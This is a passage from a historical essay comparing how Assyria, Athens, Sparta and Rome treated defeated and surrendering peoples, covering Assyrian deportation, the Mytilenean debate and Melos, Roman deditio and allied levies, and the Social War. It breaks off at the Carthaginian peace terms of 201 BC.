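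Sennacherib had less need to storm Jerusalem once Hezekiah had paid. He gave part of Judah's territory to its Philistine neighbours, which left the kingdom too small to be much of a threat, and it kept paying tribute. Jerusalem kept its king even though it had refused a summons to surrender, while Lachish lost its people. The difference depended as much on what Hezekiah could pay and how difficult an assault on Jerusalem would have been as on any rule about resistance.

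### Deportation as an alternative to killing

The promised land of grain and wine resembled actual Assyrian policy. From the ninth century to the seventh, the Assyrians moved groups of people across the empire. Radner finds that they normally kept families together and let them bring their possessions, and that officials tried to keep the deportees healthy and well supplied on the way. Jako (2022) also finds concern for the deportees' welfare in official letters, and suggests that the empire needed people in places it wanted to develop.

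Assyrian officials chose deportees deliberately. When the texts specify who had to go, they name leading townspeople, craftsmen, scholars and soldiers. Esarhaddon's list from Memphis, the Egyptian capital he took in 671 BC, begins with the royal family and charioteers and goes on to dream interpreters, snake charmers, brewers and shipwrights. A few Egyptian scribes and dream interpreters soon appear on a list of scholars at his court in Nineveh.

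In an inscription translated by the Assyriologist Eckart Frahm, Sargon II says that he took 27,280 people from Samaria, the capital of the northern kingdom of Israel, picked out 200 chariot soldiers for his royal corps and settled the rest in Assyria. A military list from about a decade later names thirteen chariot commanders from Samaria who served in the Assyrian army. Two of their names contain the name of Yahweh, the god of Israel. Other Samarians worked as carpenters and potters on Sargon's new capital.

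Assyria also resettled the places it had emptied within its provinces. Radner reconstructs one circular exchange of people that took roughly a decade. Samarians were sent to a Median town some 1,300 kilometres away in a straight line, Medes to the city of Ashur, and 6,300 Assyrians who had opposed Sargon's seizure of power to Hamath in Syria. People from Hamath, which had also rebelled, were sent to Samaria. Sargon described the removal of the Assyrians as a pardon. It moved his opponents away from the centre of power and made them rebuild a ruined city, pay taxes and serve in his army.

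Deportation could therefore remove much of a community's capacity to rebel, as a massacre would, while preserving its labour. It separated leaders and soldiers from the people they might have led. A conqueror without settlers of his own could move another defeated people onto the vacated land, so the farms did not stand empty for long.

Radner objects to the word "deportation" because it suggests marginalisation and extermination, whereas the kings said that they counted the newcomers among the people of Assyria. Some newcomers did prosper. One family from Median country, still known by the name of its old homeland, did business in Ashur until the city fell in 614 BC. But the archives favour families that did well, because people who died on the road left none. Officials did care for their captives' health, but one would expect that of men responsible for delivering a workforce. A carving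 reproduced in *Assyrian Deportation and Resettlement* (2019) shows four deportees with sacks over their shoulders and a soldier waving a mace at them.

The best-known estimate of how many people the Assyrians deported comes from the historian Bustenay Oded. In 1979 he counted 157 mass deportations in the sources, which give the number of people for 43 of them. Assuming those 43 were typical, he estimated a total of about 4.4 million, give or take 900,000, or some 28,000 people per deportation. Other writers often round the total to 4.5 million.

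The calculation depends on royal boasts, and kings were probably more likely to record a number when it was impressive. Sennacherib's figure of 200,150 people from Judah, scaled up in the same way, adds about 730,000 to the total by itself. The figure for Samaria also varies between copies of Sargon's inscriptions, from 24,280 to 27,290. Radner doubts that the numbers are accurate but still thinks the programme was enormous. Archaeology gives that view some support. Creamer (2025) reports in *Aššur’s Newcomers* that the occupied area of Ashur, where some deportees settled, almost doubled in the eighth and seventh centuries.

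### Babylon and the fall of Nineveh

These methods worked worst in Babylonia, a rich neighbour whose gods the Assyrians also worshipped. It broke away in 721 BC, defeated Sargon's army the next year and stayed independent until 710. Sennacherib tried ruling it through Bel-ibni and then through his own eldest son. In 694 the Elamites, from what is now south-western Iran, captured the son and probably killed him.

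Sennacherib took his revenge in 689. He claimed to have destroyed Babylon's houses and temples and dug canals through the site to flood it, so that nobody would recognise where the city had stood. His son Esarhaddon began rebuilding it within about a decade. To explain the change, Esarhaddon's scribes wrote that the god Marduk had condemned Babylon to seventy years of ruin but then turned the number upside down, reducing it to eleven. In cuneiform, the signs for 70 become 11 when their order is reversed.

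Esarhaddon apparently thought a functioning Babylon was more useful than a ruined one, but he had not found a way to hold it. Shamash-shumu-ukin's revolt of 652 took four years to put down. Tushingham notes that Babylonia never became an ordinary set of provinces, and thinks the war probably hastened the empire's decline. Frahm calls the reigns of Sennacherib, Esarhaddon and Ashurbanipal Assyria's "imperial heydays", but Nineveh fell less than twenty years after Ashurbanipal died.

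Novotny, Jeffers and Frame partly blame Ashurbanipal for Assyria's fall, because he managed his succession less carefully than his father had. Royal relatives and officials fought over power, and in 612 an alliance of Babylonians and Medes destroyed Nineveh. The last Assyrian king lost his remaining base at Harran three years later. Assyria's methods had kept many separate peoples from regaining independence, sometimes for generations, but they relied on an army that was free to march against the next rebel. They were much less effective when the Assyrians were fighting each other and two strong enemies attacked together.

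The fathers or grandfathers of some of the Medes who joined the attack may have sworn the oath of 672. In the 1950s British archaeologists found the eastern rulers' copies in pieces in the throne room of a temple at Kalhu, another Assyrian royal city that fell in 612. Taylor, on Oracc, wonders whether the Medes carried the tablets there to smash them.

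## Athens at Mytilene and Melos

Athenian citizens decided what happened to a rebel city by a show of hands after hearing speeches on both sides, whereas in Assyria the king decided. Athens had led a Greek alliance against Persia in the early fifth century BC and gradually turned the alliance into an empire, in which most of the cities around the Aegean Sea paid it tribute. From 431 to 404, with one interruption, Athens fought a war against Sparta and its Peloponnesian allies, and some of Athens's subjects took the opportunity to revolt.

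### The two votes on Mytilene

Mytilene, the main city on the island of Lesbos, revolted against Athens in 428 BC. It had been one of Athens's most favoured allies and still had its own walls and warships. An Athenian force under the general Paches besieged it until the following year, when the common people got hold of weapons and insisted on surrender. *The Mitylenian Debate*, an extract from the history of the war by Thucydides, who served in it as an Athenian general, describes what followed.

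The Athenian assembly first voted to kill all the adult men of Mytilene and enslave the women and children. The voters were angry that a privileged ally had revolted and that a Peloponnesian fleet had dared to cross the Aegean to help it. They sent a ship to Paches with the order. By the next morning many of them thought it cruel to condemn a whole city for what some of its people had done, and the authorities agreed to hold a second debate.

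Cleon, who had carried the first motion, told the Athenians that their empire was a despotism and that its subjects obeyed only because Athens was strong. He said Athens had not oppressed Mytilene. If Athens treated it no worse than a city the enemy had forced to rebel, he argued, every other subject would revolt on the slightest pretext, since success would bring freedom and failure "nothing so very terrible". Athens would then have to fight one city after another. He refused to make an exception for the common people, because they had joined the revolt when they could have come over to Athens.

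His opponent Diodotus replied that the assembly was not a court and should consider only how to make Mytilene useful. He argued that people still committed crimes punishable by death because hope and greed persuaded them that they would succeed, and that no city had ever revolted without believing it could win. At present, a city whose revolt was failing came to terms while it could still repay Athens's expenses and go on paying tribute. If surrender meant death, the next rebels would prepare better and hold out longer, and Athens would pay for a long siege only to capture a ruined town that yielded no revenue. Killing the common people would also help aristocrats who wanted to revolt elsewhere. The people in most cities favoured Athens, but they would have no reason to oppose a revolt if Athens punished the innocent along with the guilty.

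Cleon assumed that rebels weigh the prize against the penalty, so a heavier penalty would mean fewer revolts. Diodotus thought they hardly consider the penalty at first because they expect to win. It matters to them once the revolt is failing and they have to judge whether surrendering will get them better treatment than fighting on. Someone who already faces the maximum punishment has nothing more to lose, which economists call a problem of marginal deterrence.

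Cleon and Diodotus could both be partly right, since a threat of massacre might prevent some revolts and prolong others. Neither offered much evidence about which effect was larger. Cleon complained that Mytilene had seen Athens subdue its neighbours and had learned nothing. This supports Diodotus's case more than Cleon's, although Cleon could have replied that Athens had punished those neighbours too lightly.

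Diodotus told the Athenians to set pity aside. Many of them had come back to the assembly because they felt pity, so he may have been giving them a practical reason to do what they already wanted. His motion passed narrowly on a show of hands.

A second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first. Envoys from Mytilene supplied wine and barley-cakes and promised the crew a large reward, and the men ate at their oars and slept in turns. The first crew was in no hurry to deliver such an order. Paches had just read the order and was preparing to carry it out when the second ship arrived.

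On Cleon's motion, Athens still executed the men whom Paches had sent back as leaders of the revolt, "rather more than a thousand" of them. Scholars dispute the number. According to a note in the 1919 Loeb translation of Thucydides, the editor Steup thought it too large to fit earlier passages about these prisoners and proposed thirty instead. Greek scribes used letters as numerals, and a copyist could have confused Λ (30) with the similar-looking Α (1,000). The correction is a guess, but if it is right, Diodotus won more completely than the usual text suggests.

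The Athenians also pulled down Mytilene's walls and took its ships. They divided the land of Lesbos, except for the territory of the city of Methymna, into 3,000 allotments, set aside 300 for the gods and assigned the rest by lot to Athenians. The Lesbians went on farming the land and paid the new owners two minae, or 200 drachmas, a year for each allotment. The rent on the 2,700 allotments came to 90 talents a year and went to individual Athenians, not to the treasury. Mytilene had lost its leaders, its means of fighting and the ownership of its land, but most of its people were alive and producing income for Athenians.

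### Melos, 416 BC

Melos, a small island in the southern Aegean, was a Spartan colony that had refused to join the Athenian empire. It stayed neutral at first and became openly hostile only after the Athenians ravaged its land. In 416, during an uneasy peace with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships, eight of them from Chios and Lesbos. Thucydides puts the troops at 1,200 Athenian heavy infantry, 320 archers and about 1,500 heavy infantry from the allies. History Today's *Might and Right* estimates that Melos had only about 500 adult men.

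Before attacking, the generals sent envoys to negotiate, and the Melian leaders made them speak away from the people. Thucydides sets out the exchange almost like a play in *The Melian Dialogue*. The envoys asked Melos to become an ally that paid tribute and kept its own land. They declined to argue that this was just, saying that justice came into question only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must", in the translation that Fordham University reproduces. They appealed to interest instead, much as Diodotus had, arguing that the Melians would escape destruction and that Athens would be richer if they survived.

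The Melians proposed to remain neutral and friendly. The envoys answered that Athens's subjects would take this friendship as a sign of weakness, because they believed that Athens left cities free only out of fear. They added that leaving a weak island alone was especially awkward for a naval power. The Melians replied that if Athens attacked Melos, every neutral state would expect to be next and would side with Athens's enemies. The envoys were not concerned about neutrals on the mainland, who felt safe and would be slow to act. They feared independent islanders and resentful subjects, who were more likely to do something rash. Both predictions could be true, since they concerned different groups, Athens's subjects and the neutral states.

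The Melians also trusted in the gods and in Sparta, which they thought would be ashamed to abandon its own colonists. The envoys correctly predicted that the Spartans would not cross to an island while Athens controlled the sea.

When the Melians refused to submit, the Athenians built a wall around the town, left a force to guard it and took most of the army home. The Melians twice captured weakly guarded sections of the wall, bringing in food the first time. In the winter Athens sent reinforcements, traitors inside the town helped the besiegers, and the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed the men of military age, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 of their own people to settle the island.

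### How to read the dialogue

Most readers have found the Athenian envoys repulsive, but Bosworth (1993) defends them in *The humanitarian aspect of the Melian Dialogue*. The envoys had come to obtain a surrender, and they kept the discussion to survival because the Melians were likely to die if they acted on their hopes. Under the terms offered, Melos would have survived as a community. The Melians used "slavery" as a metaphor for paying tribute, but their resistance led to literal enslavement. The generals could not easily have accepted neutrality, because they had orders from the assembly, and Athenians punished commanders who made agreements on their own authority. In the fourth century they executed a general named Callisthenes for an unauthorised truce.

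This defends the envoys better than it defends Athens, which had created the danger they warned about. It also doesn't explain why the Athenians killed men who had eventually surrendered. Other scholars, including Wolfgang Liebeschuetz, whom Bosworth quotes, think Thucydides deliberately presented the Athenians as "wrong and deluded".

Some critics have doubted that the Melian dialogue took place as Thucydides reports it. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek critic of the first century BC, could not believe that Athenian generals would insist so openly on force. The Victorian historian George Grote thought that a civilised conqueror would at least offer a sham justification, and concluded that Thucydides had invented the exchange for dramatic effect. Thucydides was in exile at the time and was not present. Bosworth replies that the Melian side probably numbered dozens, enough for the details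 to become widely known.

The wording of the dialogue is almost certainly Thucydides's own, as it is in the speeches on Mytilene. But he had held command in the same war and knew how Athenians argued about their empire, so the reasoning is worth taking seriously even if nobody on Melos expressed it so clearly. The evidence for the siege, the killing and the settlement does not depend on the dialogue.

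### Why surrender did not save the Melians

Diodotus's warning also applied to Melos, because the next island under siege could reasonably conclude that surrender was pointless. Thucydides reports no debate in Athens about the Melians, so it is unclear whether anyone repeated the argument. Cleon had died in 422, so he cannot have been responsible for the decree. A later tradition connects the politician Alcibiades with it, but Bosworth finds the details suspect.

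Athens had already rejected Diodotus's approach at Scione, a city in northern Greece that went over to the Spartan general Brasidas in 423, two days after Athens and Sparta had agreed a truce. Scione stood on a peninsula that Athens could cut off by land, which made it in effect an island. Thucydides writes that the Athenians were furious that even islanders now dared to revolt against them when they ruled the sea. On Cleon's motion, they voted at once to destroy the city and kill its citizens.

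Scione, already under sentence of death, held out until the summer of 421, as Diodotus would have predicted. Its people may also have expected better, since Athens had treated the neighbouring rebel city of Mende fairly leniently after recovering it. According to History of War, the peace treaty of 421 released any Spartans and Spartan allies trapped in Scione but excluded its inhabitants. Thucydides reports that when the city fell, the Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and gave the land to allies from Plataea, a city that Sparta had destroyed. The war that had made Scione's revolt dangerous was over for the moment, so the killing had no immediate military use.

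The encyclopedia article *Athens and Melos* notes that Mytilene, like Melos, surrendered unconditionally after dissent within the city. The manner of surrender therefore does not explain their different fates. Money probably explains some of the difference. Lesbos was large, and Athenians could draw rent from their 2,700 allotments there only if the Lesbians stayed to work them. Melos had refused to join the empire, so Athens lost no regular income by destroying it, and 500 settlers could take over the land. At Scione, the land went to the Plataeans, who needed somewhere to live.

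Reputation seems to have counted for at least as much. Melos, a small island, had defied Athens in front of Athenian subjects, held out for months and twice embarrassed the besiegers. This fits the motive van Wees calls "conspicuous destruction" and also finds in the Greek stories of Troy, where the victors killed all the men and enslaved the women and children. The anger about Scione fits it too. But Mytilene, with its own fleet and Spartan support, had challenged Athens more seriously than Melos did, and Athens spared most of its people. A desire for display cannot explain that decision, which the Athenians made by a margin of a few votes after a second debate.

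The killings had a poor record as a deterrent. The Melians still refused to submit five years after Athens killed the men of Scione. Xenophon reports in *Hellenica* that when Athens lost its fleet in 405, every subject city except Samos deserted it immediately. Fear may have kept some of them from revolting earlier, but there is no way to know how many.

### Athens at Sparta's mercy

The Spartan admiral Lysander captured that fleet at Aegospotami, near the Hellespont, and put his Athenian prisoners to death. When the news reached Athens, Xenophon writes, nobody slept, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians, the Scionaeans and others. Lysander let Athenian garrisons elsewhere go free on condition that they sailed home, so that the extra people would use up the city's food sooner. On his way to blockade Athens, he gathered as many surviving Melians as he could and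 gave them back their island. Plutarch, in *Lysander*, adds that he restored the Scionaeans too. Athens had nearly destroyed both communities, but enough people had survived slavery or exile to return.

The Athenians then behaved as Diodotus had said a desperate city would. They were convinced that surrender meant slavery or worse, so they refused to ask for peace even while people were starving. When they finally sent envoys, Sparta demanded that they tear down ten stadia (a little under two kilometres) of each of the two long walls connecting the city to its port at Piraeus. The Athenians imprisoned a man named Archestratus for recommending that they accept. The politician Theramenes offered to find out whether Sparta wanted the walls down to enslave the city or only as a guarantee of good faith. He stayed with Lysander for more than three months, waiting until hunger had made the Athenians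 willing to agree to anything.

By the spring of 404 Sparta had to decide what to do with the Athenians. At a meeting of its allies, Corinth and Thebes urged Sparta to destroy Athens, and many other Greeks agreed. Plutarch reports a story that a Theban named Erianthus proposed levelling the city and leaving the countryside as pasture for sheep. Sparta refused. It required the Athenians to demolish the long walls and the fortifications of Piraeus, hand over all but twelve of their ships, take back their exiles, and follow Sparta in war by land and sea. Athens kept its people and its land but lost the means of ruling an empire or withstanding another siege.

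The Spartans said they would not enslave a Greek city that had done great service in the Persian wars. In the Roman historian Justin's version, translated on the website Attalus, they refused "to pluck out one of the two eyes of Greece". Their gratitude may have been sincere, and it was certainly a respectable public reason for sparing Athens, but they had fought the city for 27 years in spite of it. Plutarch also tells of a banquet where a man from Phocis sang a chorus from Euripides's *Electra* and the commanders pitied a city that had produced such poets, though this probably had little effect on policy.

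Polyaenus, a Greek writer of the second century AD who collected military stratagems, gives a more calculating motive. In his account, also on Attalus, Lysander argued that destroying Athens would make its neighbour Thebes stronger and more dangerous to Sparta, while an Athens under rulers loyal to Sparta could watch the Thebans and stop them from growing too powerful. Polyaenus wrote more than five centuries later and knew that Thebes had gone on to defeat Sparta, so hindsight may have shaped the speech. Still, it fits the situation better than the other explanations, because Thebes would have gained most from an empty Attica, the territory around Athens, and Sparta had no obvious reason to strengthen Thebes.

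Sparta's plan to disarm Athens rather than destroy it soon went wrong. Sparta installed an oligarchy, the Thirty, backed by 700 of its own soldiers, and the new rulers killed so many citizens that refugees filled Thebes and Argos. Thebes, which had wanted Athens destroyed, now sheltered the exiles who overthrew the Thirty in 403. Disarmament kept Athens out of a major war against Sparta for nine years. In 395 the Athenians voted to join Thebes in such a war, even though, as Xenophon notes, Piraeus still had no walls. A year later the Athenian admiral Conon, commanding a fleet that Persia had paid for, destroyed the Spartan navy.

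Sparta benefited somewhat from sparing Athens, though only much later. By 370 BC Thebes had beaten the Spartan army and was threatening Sparta itself, so Sparta sent envoys to ask Athens for help. The Athenians were sceptical, but according to Xenophon the argument that impressed them most was that Thebes had once wanted to destroy Athens and Sparta had prevented it. They voted to send their army.

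## How Rome turned defeated Italians into soldiers

Between the fourth century BC and the middle of the third, Rome brought the whole Italian peninsula under its leadership. It obliged most of the peoples it defeated to fight in its later wars, some as citizens and many more as allies. Unlike Sparta in 370 BC, it therefore did not have to rely on gratitude for military help.

### What a surrendering people handed over

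Livy gives the formula for deditio, Rome's ritual of unconditional surrender, in his account of Collatia, a town near Rome that submitted to King Tarquin. The king asked the envoys whether the people of Collatia had sent them to surrender, and then whether that people was independent, since only an independent people could surrender itself. They said yes to both. He then asked whether they surrendered themselves, their people and their "city, lands, water, boundaries, temples, sacred vessels, all things divine and human" to him and the Roman people. They said yes, and he accepted the surrender.

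Livy set this scene some five centuries before his own time, so he can hardly have known what anyone said. But the formula is older than Livy. Colwill points out that the playwright Plautus put a similar list into a comedy in the 190s BC, presumably expecting his audience to recognise it.

Rome could then keep everything, but it usually gave most of it back. A bronze tablet from Alcántara in western Spain, translated in Attalus' *Surrender of a Spanish Community to L. Caesius*, records that in 104 BC a people whose name is partly lost surrendered to the Roman commander Lucius Caesius. After consulting a council about what to demand, he ordered the people to hand over the captives, horses and mares they had taken. Another translation, EAGLE's *AE 1984, 0495*, adds weapons to the list. Once they obeyed, he declared them free and returned the land, buildings and laws they had possessed the day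 before, for as long as the Roman people and Senate wished.

Colwill thinks the council belonged to the surrendering people, and sees the tablet as evidence that Roman commanders negotiated. In the translation on Attalus, it is Caesius's own advisory council, which a Roman commander normally consulted on such decisions. If that translation is right, the tablet shows that Caesius was lenient but not that he negotiated.

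A commander's leniency also needed approval at Rome. When the Faliscans surrendered in 241 BC, the Roman people reportedly wanted to wipe them out. A priest named Papirius, who had helped draft the terms, talked them out of it. The Faliscans survived but lost their hilltop town.

### The Aetolians and the iron collars

Romans called this act entrusting oneself to their *fides*, usually translated as "faith". In 191 BC the Aetolians, a league of communities in central Greece, learned how little this guaranteed. They had sided with the Seleucid king Antiochus III against Rome, and they sought peace soon after the Romans drove him out of Greece. Polybius describes what happened in *The Histories*, a Greek account of Rome's rise from the second century BC.

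A Roman officer, Valerius Flaccus, advised the Aetolian envoys to stop justifying themselves and ask for pardon. They decided to commit themselves to Roman faith, supposing this would get them better terms. The consul Acilius Glabrio asked whether they really meant it, and when they said yes he began giving orders. No Aetolian was to cross to Asia, and they had to hand over two of their allies, one a king. The envoys' leader, Phaeneas, objected that this was neither just nor Greek. Glabrio asked how they could still talk about honour after surrendering, and had a chain and an iron collar brought for each envoy. His officers persuaded him to relent because the men were ambassadors. When the news reached Aetolia, people were so angry that nobody would attend the meeting called to ratify the surrender, and the war went on.

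The historian Erich Gruen thinks Polybius exaggerated the misunderstanding. Greeks had dealt with Roman *fides* before, and Phaeneas himself had heard another Roman general explain it a few years earlier. Gruen puts more weight on Glabrio's temper and ambition. Moreno Leoni replies in *The Failure of the Aetolian Deditio as a Didactic Cultural Clash* that this earlier explanation would have misled Phaeneas. The general who gave it had refused to give the Aetolians certain Greek cities because those cities had surrendered to Rome willingly, which made surrender look like a form of protection.

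Surrender was often safe, but those who surrendered depended on the judgement of the commander who accepted their surrender and of the Senate behind him. Colwill argues that custom and reputation restrained most commanders, since destroying people under one's protection was disgraceful. No outside power could enforce that custom, as the Carthaginians discovered after they surrendered in 149 BC.

### The settlement of 338 BC

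Deditio, or formal surrender, left a defeated people's future status open. Rome's most important early decision about status was the settlement after the Latin revolt. Machiavelli took this settlement as his model. In Livy's version of the speech that opened the debate, Camillus reminded the senators that Latium had supplied "a splendid army of allies" for many of their great wars, and added that the firmest empire is one whose subjects are glad to obey.

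Livy lists what the Senate decided for each town:

- Lanuvium, Aricia, Nomentum and Pedum received full Roman citizenship. Tusculum kept the citizenship it already had, and Rome punished only a few individuals there.
- Velitrae, which had rebelled repeatedly, lost its walls. Rome banished its senators beyond the Tiber and gave their land to colonists.
- Antium, a port, lost its warships and the right to own any. Rome sent colonists there too, but let the inhabitants enrol among them and become citizens.
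- Tibur and Praeneste lost land. The other Latin towns could no longer trade, intermarry or hold councils with each other.
- Capua, the largest city of Campania, received the private rights of Roman citizens because its aristocracy had refused to join the revolt. Several neighbouring towns got the same.

The ban on councils helped Rome as much as the confiscations did. Each town now had its own relationship with Rome and its own privileges to lose, and the towns had no common body in which to plan another revolt. Rome applied similar terms to the rest of Italy as it expanded, and four broad grades emerged over the next century.

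| Status | Position | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Full citizens | Could vote and stand for office at Rome | Service in the legions and the citizens' war tax |
| Citizens without the vote | Had a Roman's private rights, and often their own local magistrates | The same service and tax |
| Latins | Governed themselves, and could trade and marry with Romans | Troops to serve beside the legions |
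| Other allies | Governed themselves under separate treaties | Troops or ships, and obedience in foreign policy |

The Latins soon included many people who had never lived in Latium. Rome founded Latin colonies on confiscated land across Italy, and Romans who joined one gave up their citizenship in return for a farm. The colonists also kept watch on the peoples whose land they occupied.

### Soldiers instead of tribute

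Most allies paid Rome no regular tribute, but they raised, equipped and paid troops when Rome asked for them. They otherwise kept their own laws, language and magistrates, though they had no say in whether Rome went to war. In return, they gained protection from invaders and from each other, and their soldiers received a share of the plunder. This share was normally the same as a Roman soldier's, but a commander could give them less. Livy reports that in 177 BC one consul gave the allies half as much as the Romans, and that they marched behind his triumphal chariot in angry silence.

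The arrangement let Rome control Italy with few tax collectors or permanent garrisons, and each defeated people helped it defeat the next. It also gave Rome a reason to keep fighting, because an ally that owed only soldiers was of little use in a year of peace.

Polybius gives the best evidence for the size of the system in his account of 225 BC, when a large army of Gauls crossed the Apennines into Etruria. He traces the war to a Roman law, passed about seven years earlier, that gave citizens land from which Rome had driven the Senones, a Gallic people. Neighbouring Gauls concluded that Rome was no longer fighting for supremacy but to expel and exterminate them. The peoples of Italy feared the Gauls and joined Rome willingly, because each thought its own city was in danger.

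Rome ordered its allies to send lists of their men of military age. According to Polybius, the Latins reported 80,000 infantry and 5,000 cavalry, and the Samnites, who had trapped a Roman army at the Caudine Forks a century before, reported 70,000 and 7,000. With the peoples of the south and the central Apennines, the allies listed 250,000 infantry and 35,000 cavalry. The Romans and Campanians listed another 250,000 infantry and 23,000 cavalry. Including the men already in the field, Polybius counted more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry.

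The total may be too high. If the lists included men already serving, Polybius counted them twice. He also wanted to impress readers with how great a power Hannibal, the Carthaginian general, attacked seven years later with fewer than 20,000 men. The proportions are probably more reliable. Polybius writes elsewhere that the allies normally supplied as many infantry as Rome and three times as many cavalry. In the reserve that guarded Rome in 225, allied infantry outnumbered citizen infantry 30,000 to 20,000.

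Rome kept a schedule of the troops each ally owed, the formula togatorum or "list of toga-wearers". It has not survived, and historians disagree about how it worked. Arnold Toynbee supposed that it set the maximum number of men Rome could demand from each community. Peter Brunt argued that each community owed a certain number of men for every legion Rome raised that year. A fixed maximum would have protected the allies in a long war, while under Brunt's scheme their burden would have grown with the number of legions.

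### Cannae and the fate of Capua

Hannibal understood that Rome's strength depended on its Italian allies. After his early victories in Italy, he held his Roman prisoners but sent the allied ones home without ransom, telling them that he had come to free Italy from Rome. Herennius had given the Samnites much the same advice, to release their prisoners unharmed, but Hannibal followed it only for the allies, who made up half of the enemy's army.

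In 216 BC Rome sent eight legions against Hannibal, more than it had ever fielded before, according to Polybius. Rome's allies supplied about as many infantry as the legions did. Hannibal surrounded and destroyed this army at Cannae, in south-east Italy. Livy puts the dead at about 48,000 and Polybius at about 70,000.

Many southern allies then changed sides, including most of the Samnites, the Lucanians and Capua, but more than half of the allies, measured by population, stayed with Rome. All the Latin colonies were loyal at first, as were Etruria, Umbria and most of the central Apennines. Many communities had reason to stay because a neighbour that had defected was an old enemy. Rome also still had armies in the field, and Hannibal could not protect every town that joined him.

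The Italians who defected to Hannibal were less useful to him than they had been to Rome. In Livy's account, Capua made him promise that no Campanian would be forced to serve in his army. Hannibal had to ask less of Rome's allies to win them over, so he could not replace his losses as Rome could. But loyalty to Rome had limits too. In 209 BC twelve of the thirty Latin colonies said they had no more men or money to give. Rome was too hard pressed to punish them until 204 BC, when it demanded double contingents from them.

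When Capua surrendered to a Roman siege in 211 BC, it received none of the leniency that formal surrender (deditio) often brought. Livy reports that some of its senators poisoned themselves beforehand and that the Roman commander Fulvius Flaccus beheaded about seventy leading men. At one town, Flaccus received a letter from the Senate before the executions but left it unopened until they were over because he suspected it would tell him to wait. Rome imprisoned some 300 nobles. Livy says it also sold most of the citizens into slavery, but his later account of decrees about where Campanians could live suggests that many remained free.

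Some Romans wanted to demolish Capua. The Senate kept the buildings because the farmers of Campania's exceptionally fertile land needed somewhere to live, but it abolished the city's council, assembly and magistrates and took the land for the Roman state. Capua had enjoyed more privileges than most allies, and Rome wanted the other allies to see what Capua had lost.

### Did Rome negotiate or conquer?

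The archaeologist Terrenato (2019) argues in *The early Roman expansion into Italy* that conquest mattered much less than most historians suppose. In his view, the landed families of central and southern Italy negotiated a "grand bargain" to share in a common state and keep their positions at home. His argument starts from the fact that many communities allied with Rome without having lost a war to it (Thornton 2021). His archaeological evidence, quoted by Architexturez, is that excavators find little destruction at places ancient writers describe as sacked, and that local noble families went on using their tombs.

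Capua partly supports this view. Helm (2020), in the review *Nicola Terrenato, The Early Roman Expansion into Italy*, notes that rival factions struggled for power there after the city first surrendered to Rome in the fourth century, and that the pro-Roman side won and secured large privileges. Yet the politician who led Capua over to Hannibal was married to a Roman noblewoman. Such marriages did not prevent the defection, though Livy says they delayed it.

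Veii fits Terrenato's argument less well. Rome captured this Etruscan city, about ten miles away, in 396 BC after a siege that Livy says lasted ten years. In his account, the Romans killed people in the streets until their commander, the grandfather of the Camillus of 338, told them to spare the unarmed. The next day he sold the free survivors into slavery. Rome annexed the land, divided much of it among its own citizens, and later gave citizenship and farms to Veientines who had deserted to it during the war. According to Helm, Terrenato regards Veii as an exception, a fusion of two communities with unusually close ties, but that description seems to understate the killing and enslavement.

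Helm also finds the theory less convincing for the Samnite Wars. Land confiscation was too common to count as an exception. Livy reports that after capturing Privernum in 341 BC, Rome gave back the town but kept two-thirds of its territory. Key to Umbria's *Political Settlements in 340 BC* describes how Rome took land from the Latins and Capua a year later. In 268 Rome moved many of the Picentes from the Adriatic side of Italy to the opposite coast. In 180 it marched the Apuani, a Ligurian people, from their mountains to distant plains because the consuls saw no other way to end the war.

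Baker (2021), in *Spare No One*, finds that in virtually every war of the third and second centuries BC Roman armies killed or enslaved populations, executed prisoners or burned cities. According to Colwill, such violence was an accepted practice but not the typical outcome, and surrender usually prevented it. *Violence and the Roman Way of Warfare* (2020) concludes that the evidence cannot settle whether Rome was unusually brutal.

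The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Much of Baker's evidence comes from wars outside Italy, where Rome had fewer ties with local nobles. Continuous use of family tombs shows that the rich kept their position, but it reveals little about poorer people who lost their farms or their freedom. The slave trade also left no burned layer for excavators to find. Noble families could well have bargained with Rome, and the fate of Veii gave them a strong reason to.

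### The Social War

By the late second century BC, no foreign army seriously threatened the peninsula for long, so the allies needed Roman protection less, but they were still fighting Rome's wars. The Roman historian Velleius records their complaint that they supplied twice as many soldiers as the citizens and had no share in the state they had made great. In 91 BC a tribune named Drusus proposed giving them citizenship and was murdered. The people of Asculum, east of Rome, then killed a Roman official and every other Roman in the town.

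Much of central and southern Italy joined the revolt, which historians call the Social War, from *socii*, Latin for "allies". The rebels set up their own capital and senate and minted coins that showed the Italian bull goring the Roman wolf. Most accounts say they wanted to become Roman citizens on equal terms, but the coins suggest that some would have preferred independence.

The Italian rebels were far more dangerous than ordinary rebels because they had trained and fought beside the legions for generations and knew Roman methods as well as the Romans did. Disarmed subjects could not have put such pressure on Rome. Rome had kept the Italians armed because it needed their soldiers, and it had left most of them under their own commanders and magistrates, who could now organise the same men against it.

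Rome stopped the revolt from spreading by conceding citizenship. A law of 90 BC offered it to allies who had stayed loyal, and further grants followed for others who laid down their arms. Rome won most of the remaining battles, but by 87 BC almost every free community south of the river Po had gained the right to citizenship. Velleius puts the dead at more than 300,000, which is probably too high.

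The Senate at first tried to put the new citizens into a few voting districts where their votes would count for little, but abandoned the plan after more fighting. The surviving summaries of Livy's lost books give 394,336 citizens in the census of 115 BC and 900,000 in the census of 70 BC.

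## Carthage, Corinth and the client states Rome kept

Rome wanted soldiers from the Italians it defeated. It at first wanted money and disarmament from Carthage, a rich trading city on the coast of what is now Tunisia, but later it wanted the city gone. The Carthaginians surrendered without a fight in 149 BC and handed over their weapons. Rome then ordered them to leave their city. When they refused, Rome besieged Carthage for three years and destroyed it.

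### The treaty of 201 BC

Hannibal's war ended after the Roman general Scipio Africanus defeated him in North Africa in 202 BC. Appian's *The Punic Wars*, a Greek history from the second century AD, gives the terms of the peace. Carthage kept its city and its African territory. It gave up its elephants and all but ten of its warships, and had to pay 250 talents of silver a year for fifty years. (Other accounts give a total of 10,000 talents, or 200 a year.) It could not fight Masinissa, the king of neighbouring Numidia, or any other friend of Rome. Carthage needed Rome's consent for any war outside its own borders, according to Vogel-Weidemann's *Carthago Delenda Est* (1989). Scipio also took 150 children as hostages until the treaty came into force.

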